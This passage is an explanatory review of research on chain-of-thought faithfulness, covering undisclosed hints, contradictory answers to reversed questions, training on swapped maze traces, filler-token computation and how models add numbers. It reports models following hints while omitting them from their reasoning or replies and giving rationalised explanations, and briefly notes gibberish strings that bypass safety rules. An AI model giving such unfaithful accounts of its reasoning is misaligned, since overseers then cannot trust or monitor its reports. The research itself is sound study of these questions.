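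Disclosure also varied with the source of the hint. Models gave the hint as a reason 79% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, 54% when it came from the professor, and 36% when the prompt claimed that the model itself had chosen that option in an earlier conversation.

### Mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason

These rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the remaining chains raised the figure to 82.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the only grader, it was 69.7%.

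For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97% and Sonnet gave 54%. Most of the difference comes from chains that mention the professor and then give other reasons for the professor's answer. The phrase search passed these automatically, but Sonnet's instructions were to reject a chain that mentions the hint and then reasons independently. So most of the 46% that failed Sonnet's test did mention the professor. They could be rationalisations, or the model could have checked the suggestion and found it convincing.

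The choice of grader also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. OLMo-3-7B's rate is 80% under one and 57% under the other. Anyone comparing small models across studies therefore needs to know how each study graded them.

Models of this kind write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply to the user, and they may mention a hint in one but not the other. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain and the reply for words connected with the hint. In 55% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, the words were in the chain but not in the reply. This share was 59% for OLMo-3-7B and 32% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. In 12% of all such cases, the words were in neither. The search was crude, since a word as common as "source" or "evaluation" could count as acknowledging a hint, but someone who reads only the reply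 will miss many of the acknowledgments.

Small models without this training mention hints much less often. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the answers that changed when the hint was added came with a chain of thought that didn't mention it. When the hint was a hidden tag or a black square next to an option, almost none of these chains mentioned it.

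### The same answer to opposite questions

A model can lean towards an answer even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by asking questions in both directions. In one pair, models had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the Salar is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes.

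Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, by comparing latitudes. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, and many of those chains included the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair when the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. In the 2026 version of the paper, which removes many ambiguous questions, the share of flagged pairs ranges from 0.04% to 13.5%.

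GPT-4o-mini (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (7.4%), the cheaper models in their makers' ranges, had the highest rates. The full GPT-4o had a rate of only 0.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models, so we can't conclude that smaller models contradict themselves more. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not Google's budget model, had the third-highest rate (6.5%). The smallest model of known size, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, came fourth (4.5%). None of the models is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so we can't learn from this study how often small models contradict themselves.

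Some flagged pairs are not rationalisations. In about half of them, the model changed only a fact, such as the release date of a film. The wording of a question may affect which date the model gives when it doesn't know the date well. That doesn't explain the pairs in which the model keeps its facts but changes its argument. The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using its activations before it had written any steps. The best probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question, so at least some of the model's lean towards yes or no was present before it began its chain of thought.

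This matters for correct answers too, because each flagged pair contains one question that the model usually gets right. The chain about latitudes is sound, so checking its steps would reveal no error. Only the model's response to the reversed question suggests that a tendency to say "no" may have helped produce the correct answer.

### Trusting the dog

Some small models openly mention an influence they should have ignored. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" to exam questions. They tested Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters according to their names. Each model answered each of 800 questions 200 or 500 times, with and without the hint.

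One problem was to find the probability that the distances between three random points on a circle are all less than the radius. The dog suggested 1/12. Gemma wrote that it had to trust this result "based on the dog's intuition", and answered 1/12.

That happens to be correct. The three points have to fit within a sixth of the circle. Any of the three can come first going clockwise, and each of the other two must then fall within the next sixth, which gives 3 × (1/6)² = 1/12. Gemma's chain includes the influence, but the stated reason does not justify the answer. The chain is still faithful if it accurately describes how Gemma chose.

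Guo and colleagues picked this excerpt and five others as illustrations, and didn't count how often the models cited the dog. In one of the six, SmolLM3 called the dog an expert and then chose a different answer. What they did measure is how far each hint moved the answers. If a model picks an option with probability *p* without the hint and *p*′ with it, then roughly

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + Δ

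where Δ is the strength of the hint. Δ varied a lot from question to question, but its average was about the same whether the option had started at 10% or at 90%. The table applies the average Δ for each hint to an option that the model would otherwise choose 20% of the time.

| Hint in favour of the option | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B | What the hint justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
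| A professor | 92% | 88% | An increase |
| A dog | 73% | 67% | 20% |
| A predictor that is right 25% of the time | 79% | 55% | 20% |
| A predictor that is never right | 65% | 58% | 0% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model | 28% | 28% | Probably a decrease |

With four options, a predictor that is right a quarter of the time is only guessing, so its choice gives no information about the answer. If a predictor is never right, the option it picks must be wrong, yet both models moved towards that option. Both chose C less often when told that a professor thought the answer was not C, so they could reject an option when the hint did so directly. They failed when they had to work out what a source's unreliability implied.

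A friend's opinion influenced the three language models' answers about as much as a dog's did. To explore how this could happen, Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network on invented questions and rewarded it equally for following a useful source and a useless one. The useless source came to strongly influence the network's answers. They offer this only as a possible explanation for the language models' behavior.

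Following a hint isn't always a mistake. A student who is unsure of an answer would be sensible to give weight to a professor's opinion. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports that unfaithful chains are more common on questions where the model's own belief is weak. If a model follows the professor's hint on such a question without mentioning it, the fault may lie only in the failure to disclose the hint, whereas in the dog example it lies only in the decision.

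### What people leave out

People also fail to mention what influenced them. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

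Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment that is closer to the hint test. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution to find was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swung. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had thought of it. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one, and they credited that instead.

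Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such cases that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they often draw on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will even explain a choice they didn't make, an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked the volunteer to explain the choice. On three of the 15, they used sleight of hand to hand over the other face instead. The volunteers noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some justified their choice with details, such as earrings,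 that only the face they had rejected had.

These experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation of a choice can be wrong about what caused it, but they don't show that people have no insight into their thinking. Researchers could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. A volunteer who accepts the wrong photograph may have had good reasons for the original choice and forgotten them.

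K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a more general reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to. For example, someone who thinks aloud while doing a long multiplication usually gives the real intermediate results. Someone who is asked afterwards "why did you choose that?" may have to guess, because they never attended to the relevant information or no longer remember it. On this view, many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking people to explain themselves afterwards instead of reporting their thoughts as they had them.

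A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. From Ericsson and Simon's account, we would expect a person thinking aloud to report intermediate results well, but not to list every influence. The comparison is limited, because a person thinking aloud puts existing thoughts into words, whereas training rewards a model for producing suitable text whether or not the text matches anything inside the network.

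### Whether the human parallel helps

Defenders of language models sometimes argue that people can misreport their reasons and still reason, so models may too. This is a good reply to the claim that an unmentioned hint proves the absence of reasoning. Maier's participants didn't mention the swinging cord, but they still had to see that a weighted cord would swing within reach, find a weight and tie it on.

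The argument gives no grounds for thinking that a particular model reasons. We believe that people reason because they solve unfamiliar problems, notice when a plan has failed and change it. Unreliable explanations are no substitute for that evidence. The shoppers' explanations couldn't have been correct, since the stockings had no differences in quality to reason about.

We need the same independent evidence to judge whether a small model reasons, and for some tasks we have it, as with Qwen3 and the swapped boxes. If the 4-billion-parameter version failed to mention a professor's hint on an exam question, its success with the boxes would still be evidence that it reasoned about them, but wouldn't show that it had reasoned about the exam question.

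### Hints that nudge the chain

An unmentioned hint can influence an answer in two ways. It might determine the answer at once, making the chain of thought a post-hoc rationalisation. Or it might influence what the model writes in the chain, which then leads to the answer. Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues argued for the second possibility in *Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. In their view, the hint makes each sentence slightly more likely to favour the suggested option, and the effect builds up over the chain.

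Small nudges from a hint can add up to a large effect on a model's answer. Suppose a model chooses between option C and one alternative by weighing eleven considerations and going with the majority. If each consideration is equally likely to favour either option, the model will choose C half the time. If a hint raises the chance that each consideration favours C to 60%, the model will choose C about 75% of the time. Every sentence in its chain of thought could be true and relevant, and none would need to mention the hint.

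Zaman and Srivastava tested whether such chains contribute to the answer. They replaced each chain that didn't mention the hint with three dots and asked for the answer again, with the hint still in the prompt. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and up to 60% did for the 3-billion-parameter Llama with the black squares. Where the answer changed, the chain had helped to produce it. But in most settings most answers stayed the same, so the hint was enough without the chain.

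They also trained the models to forget individual steps and then asked for the answer without a chain. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The test is generous because a chain passes if any one of its steps matters. Another analysis separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain's text. It indicated that some of the hint's influence passes through chains that never mention it.

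Zaman and Srivastava suggest that many chains that don't mention a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include every influence. As evidence, they generated 128 chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one chain in a sample would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, the probability was close to 90% in samples of 16 chains. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but it is little evidence about the chains in which it doesn't. For the hidden tags and black squares, drawing more chains made almost no difference to the probability.

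A chain of thought can be biased even when the model uses it to reach its answer. A juror who has read that the defendant is guilty may go through the evidence carefully but give more weight to whatever fits that claim. We would say the juror reasoned, but we wouldn't trust the verdict. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues point out that steps written after the answer is settled can still faithfully describe how the model reached it.

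The dog's opinion seems to have acted as a nudge in one respect, adding to the model's own assessment of the options without replacing it. With the average Δ for Qwen3.5-2B, an option that starts at 10% rises to 55%, and one that starts at 50% rises to 92%. If the model had copied the dog in half of its runs and ignored it in the others, the first option would also have reached 55%, but the second only 75%. The measurements don't show whether the model made its own assessment in the written steps or inside the network.

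## Models that answer correctly after wrong or meaningless steps

Researchers can train a model on wrong or meaningless steps from the start, instead of editing a step it has written. If the model still learns to answer correctly, its answers can't have come from the content of the steps.

### Mazes with another maze's working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models started with random parameters and were trained only on mazes, so they weren't language models in the ordinary sense. Each training example listed the walls, start and goal, followed by the record of a search and then a correct path.

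The search records, or traces, came from a standard algorithm called A-star. It gives each cell it discovers a score,

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A cell five moves from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm takes the cell with the lowest score off its list, closes it, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it closes the goal. A program can replay a model's trace and flag any illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the list.

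One model trained on 500,000 mazes without traces, which are records of a search through a maze. A second trained on the same mazes with correct traces, and a third trained on them with each trace swapped for one from a different maze. The final paths in the training data were correct for all three models. The table shows how often each model found a legal path through 1,000 new mazes of each type.

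| Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

On the first three types, 92 to 98% of the second model's correct paths came after a valid trace. The third model never wrote a valid trace. It wrote out a search through a different maze, then usually gave a correct path through the one in the question.

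The researchers also trained a pair of models on mazes with randomly placed walls. The model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the correct-trace model to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. It therefore produced a correct path with a valid trace on about 46% of mazes before this training and 39% after, so the whole gain came from paths with invalid traces.

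It is unclear why swapped traces help at all. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either alone. Another possible explanation is that a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are sometimes useful. Ignoring the traces wouldn't explain the jump from 10% to 83%, though. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation, or the traces may have taught it general facts about the grid, such as which cells are next to each other. Training another model with dots in place of the traces would help distinguish these explanations.

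Nwadike and colleagues require a reasoning system to take more steps on harder problems and to stop when it is done. On familiar mazes, the correct-trace model seemed to do this, since its traces were longer when A-star's were (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal, a model trained on mazes solved five, and it often kept searching until it ran out of space.

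### The same swap in arithmetic

The maze result did not carry over to word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated problems in the style of school maths. The problems took up to 15 operations, with all arithmetic done modulo 23, so numbers wrapped around to 0 after 22. The researchers swapped traces, and they also tried scrambling the words and numbers in only the opening sentences of each trace.

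| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that always answers zero would score about 15%. The swapped traces were no better than no traces, and their average was respectable because the models could solve short problems without useful steps. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes had different layouts but fitted the same grid, whereas a longer word problem needs more operations in sequence.

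None of the models trained on scrambled traces wrote a valid trace, but one unreadable passage is enough to make a trace invalid. In the 10% row, about four-fifths of each trace was still in order, and the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers. The model may have used this remaining information, so the row is weak evidence that validity doesn't matter.

The model trained on correct traces also gave some right answers after invalid traces. These made up 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 operations, a length well beyond anything in its training. Of the 750 such cases at 23 operations, 352 had traces that the checking program couldn't parse, and 377 had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those 377, the mistake left the value unchanged, typically because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In another 119, a later step multiplied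 the error by zero. Both kinds of error happened not to affect the answer, so these cases are compatible with a model that works from what it has written.

### What a row of dots can do

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, removed all content from the steps. They gave a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters a list of codes and asked whether any three of them add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. Among 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

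On problems with 12 three-digit codes, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering was right every time. A model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance, despite making five times as many passes through its training data.

The dots help because the network does a full pass of computation for each one. At one dot it can add 75 and 22 to get 97, and at another it can add 22 and 13 to get 35. A later layer can then check every sum against the list and find that 75 cancels 35. Twelve codes make 66 pairs, and the network can work on all of them in parallel.

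Unlike written steps, dots don't let a model do more operations in sequence, because a later token can use a result computed at a dot only in a higher layer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer can solve some problems with written steps but not with any reasonable number of dots. One is working out the result of a long series of rearrangements, at least when there are enough objects.

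The model also needed very specific training. Half of its examples had dots, and the other half had written chains that listed the sums of pairs, a method that can run in parallel. On longer lists, a model trained on dots alone scored about 71%, no better than without them. Chains in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use the dots either. Pfau and colleagues note that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots, which matches the earlier findings of Wei and colleagues and of Lanham and colleagues.

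### Teaching small language models with bad working

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested what kind of reasoning trace a small model should copy in distillation, using questions that come with a passage of facts. Each trace named the type of question and picked out the relevant fact, so a program could check both parts. Even after training on correct traces, the small models often wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer. On CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time, this happened in up to 52% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B and 43% for Qwen3-1.7B. On bAbI, another question set, it happened in only about 5% of cases.

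Kambhampati and colleagues, who include the researchers behind that study, report that students trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did even better than those trained on correct traces. The finding is less striking when both kinds of trace are compared with other training material. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on CoTemp QA. The program-written correct traces and the deliberately incorrect ones gave the worst results. For every model except Qwen3-8B, the long, unedited traces of DeepSeek-R1 gave the best results, ahead of summaries of those traces and explanations written afterwards.

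Bhambri and colleagues then asked 100 people to rate the traces, 25 for each of four types. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, the raters gave DeepSeek-R1's traces 3.46 and the correct traces written by a program 4.84. The raters also found DeepSeek-R1's traces more demanding to read (4.65 against 2.31).

So the traces that people find easiest to follow aren't necessarily the best for training. The meaning of a trace may still matter, because DeepSeek-R1's traces also differed from the others in length, style and source, and the researchers had kept only those that ended in a correct answer. A mathematician's rough notes are harder to follow than a neat summary, but they may contain more of the working.

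Two other studies trained models on traces that ended in wrong answers, and got different results. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that such traces, when written by a stronger model, can improve a student model's reasoning more than solutions written by people. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did best after training only on traces with correct answers, less well on a mixture, and worse still on traces with incorrect answers. A trace with a wrong final answer may still be correct until a mistake near the end. Neither result shows that student models can learn equally well from meaningless steps.

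### The case against calling them thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling these intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". Much of their evidence comes from their own group, since Kambhampati also co-authored the maze, word-problem and question-answering studies.

Since training rewards only the final answer, the tokens just need to make a correct one more likely. The researchers therefore suggest treating them as an addition *A* to the prompt for a task *T*, chosen so that

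P(correct answer, given *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer, given *T*)

This formula does not require *A* to make sense to a reader. Strings of gibberish can get a model to break its safety rules, so text can strongly affect a model without meaning anything to us. Kambhampati and colleagues also think the human vocabulary does harm. They cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept a wrong answer. They would rather have people check the solution itself.

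The researchers don't claim that these experiments prove small models don't reason. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, but say that they don't have to, and that any match with the model's internal computation may be a coincidence inherited from human writing. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. Puduppully and colleagues say explicitly that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

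*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, describing the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next but advising against interpreting them as English. In Xin's box problems, "B C A D" is both the state that the model needs and a plain statement of what is in the boxes. In a long chain full of remarks such as "hmm" and "let me think", the state could differ from what the English says.

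### Whether ordinary small models work this way

One reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that training on garbled steps shows that a model can answer correctly without meaningful steps, but not that ordinary small models do. A model trained only on irrelevant traces is likely to learn to answer without using them.

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary small language model, on 50,000 mazes, with the traces written in English. On new mazes of the type used in training, the model was right 99.7% of the time after training without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. When the model had trained on correct traces, every correct path it gave on these two types of maze came after a valid trace.

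Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the model with swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B did before any maze training (1.3%). But swapped traces gave no benefit over training on paths alone, which is the comparison that matters. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B had already seen maze problems and only needed to learn the format. Even correct traces lowered accuracy on caves with loops, from 61.5% to 53.4%, though swapped traces lowered it much further, to 38.1%.

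Other evidence from ordinary models supports the same conclusion. Small Qwen3 models needed their written steps to solve the longer box problems, and usually followed a step that Xin had altered. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that the content of a chain of thought matters, not its length. It also gives a reason for caution about experiments that supply a model with someone else's text. In a pilot test on 335 chains reworded to be longer, the model rejected the first token of every chain based on its own predictions, even when the same model had reworded the chain under a different prompt.

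This reply argues against the claim that written steps are meaningless in general. It doesn't address the weaker claim that we can't assume they are meaningful, which Kambhampati and colleagues mostly defend. Training that rewards only answers made the maze traces less valid, but it left Qwen3-4B's logic proofs about 95% valid in the theorem-prover audit, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

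### Reasoning behind meaningless tokens

A second reply is that a model's computation can be reasoning even if the text it writes is meaningless. The best evidence comes from models far larger than those usually called small. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. Adding dots or similar filler before the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, with no special training.

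The researchers then looked at what the model was computing at the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. One question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6. On questions like this, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

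To check that the answer depended on this, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. On questions that required adding a number to a single remembered fact, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. This rate is modest, but the dots were identical in both questions, so the difference must have come from the model's computation at the dots.

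Under Shea's account, this could well count as reasoning if the same procedure works for other facts and numbers. Nwadike and colleagues would probably disagree, because there is little sign of a search that selects its next step and determines when to stop. The intermediate values appeared in the same order as when the model answered in a single pass, only spread over more positions.

Small models may not do the same. Another very large model, a Qwen3 with 480 billion parameters, gained only slightly from filler on one task and not at all on addition. The small transformer that Pfau and colleagues studied needed specially written examples to benefit from filler. An ordinary small model may do no better after writing irrelevant steps than it would by answering immediately.

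The small maze models support the second reply in one respect. The model with swapped traces found a path through 83% of new mazes. It can't have looked the paths up, because the 500,000 training mazes are a negligible share of those that fit on the grid, and it can't have copied them from a trace about a different maze. The network must have worked them out in some other way, so it did real computation even though its trace was completely invalid. It is more doubtful that this computation was an algorithm. A-star works on any maze, but this model solved only 12% of the caves and almost none of the mazes with randomly placed walls, so it seems more likely to have used a set of heuristics suited to mazes without loops.

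## How models of 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers

Researchers know much more about how small language models add two numbers than about how the maze models found their paths. In the arithmetic experiments, a model reads a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and has to give the answer as its next token. It writes no intermediate steps, so any calculation has to happen inside the network.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models use a large collection of rules of thumb. A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the models use an algorithm. The two studies looked at largely the same models. The table shows how often each model added correctly.

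| Model | Numbers from 0 to 99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Numbers from 0 to 300 (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama, 8 billion (version 3.1 on the left, 3 on the right) | 98.0% | 97% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the second uses larger numbers and its prompts contained only the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models did much better when the prompt also included an instruction, such as to output only a number.

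### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to look for the parts of the network that matter. Besides neurons, each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, addition and subtraction each needed only six attention heads. One copies the first number to the end of the prompt, another copies the plus or minus sign, and a third copies the second number. Neurons in the second half of the network then combine this information. A probe could read the correct answer from about halfway through the network, but only at the last position.

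To check that they had found the right parts (the "circuit"), the researchers replaced the activations of everything else with averages over many arithmetic problems, which carry no information about the particular problem. They then calculated

*F* = (*c* − *e*) / (*m* − *e*)

where *c* is the score of the correct answer with only the circuit working normally, *m* is its score in the full model, and *e* is its score when averages replace everything. They call *F* the circuit's faithfulness, and it averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. This kind of faithfulness is about how well part of a network reproduces the whole, and has nothing to do with written steps. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the circuit still contained every neuron in the network. What it mainly shows is that the model can do without most of its attention heads.

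The researchers then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 across the 16 most important layers. The selection differs for each operation. A program compared the problems that activated each neuron most with a list of simple patterns, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one. Some neurons respond when a number or the answer lies in a certain range, and others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. A match required an overlap of only about 60%, so many neurons fit their pattern loosely.

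The table uses three rules for 226 − 68 = 158. One comes from a real neuron, for answers between 150 and 180. The other two are illustrative examples of kinds of rules that the researchers found.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 161 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
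| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though each rule alone allows other numbers. In the real network, many more neurons each add a little to the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

Experiments that switched off neurons supported this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. In a second test, they worked out which rules should apply to a given problem and switched off the neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero. The second test is more convincing because the researchers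 had to predict from the rules alone which neurons each problem needed.

Nikankin and colleagues say that this mechanism is "somewhere in the middle" between memorisation and a robust algorithm. Any of these models could store a table of sums this small, so correct answers can't rule out memorisation. The neurons are better evidence against it, since most respond to a pattern shared by many problems rather than to one stored sum. The researchers also followed Pythia through training and found the same rules building up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a different method. But they could only start at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, so it might have memorised sums before then.

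They argue that the rules don't form an algorithm, because the rules work in no particular order and don't always give the right answer. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

This account doesn't explain how a neuron can respond to an answer ending in 8 before the network has computed that answer. For 226 − 68, the network must first combine the final 6 and the final 8, which is already a small subtraction. Neurons in the first layer help by detecting properties of a single number, such as whether it ends in 8. The classification shows when the later neurons respond, but not how they combine the two numbers.

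### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers. They found that a model's activations for a number *a* are close to

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine quantities, and *C* is a table of fitted constants that maps them to the model's much larger set of activations. The first grows steadily with *a*. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a clock face with *T* hours. As *a* increases, the point moves forward while circling, which is why the shape is called a helix.

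With numbers in this form, a model can add by rotation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. For 37 + 48, each clock starts at the position of 37 and turns by 48 hours.

| Clock | Position of 37 | Position of 48 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 2 | 3 | 5, which is a full turn, so 0 |
| 10 hours | 7 | 8 | 15, which is one turn and 5 |
| 100 hours | 37 | 48 | 85 |

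The 100-hour clock would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but its hours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise makes 85 hard to tell from 84 or 86. The hours on the 10-hour clock are 36 degrees apart, which makes the final 5 easy to read, but 75, 85 and 95 share a position. The network can identify 85 by combining the two clocks, without carrying a 1 at any step. The 2-hour and 5-hour clocks add no new information, but they separate neighbouring numbers even more clearly.

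The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it needs a way to add angles using those. School trigonometry provides one:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the 10-hour clock, 37 is at 252 degrees and 48 is at 288 degrees. The first formula gives (−0.309 × 0.309) − (−0.951 × −0.951), or about −1, and the second gives 0. These are the cosine and sine of 180 degrees, the position of 5 on the clock.

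A network could instead put numbers along a line and add their lengths, a method that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to a slide rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's own activations. The numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost perfectly along a line, but adding positions on it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in each position made most of the sums wrong.

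To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's activations. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21. Inserting only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and inserting a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations entirely.

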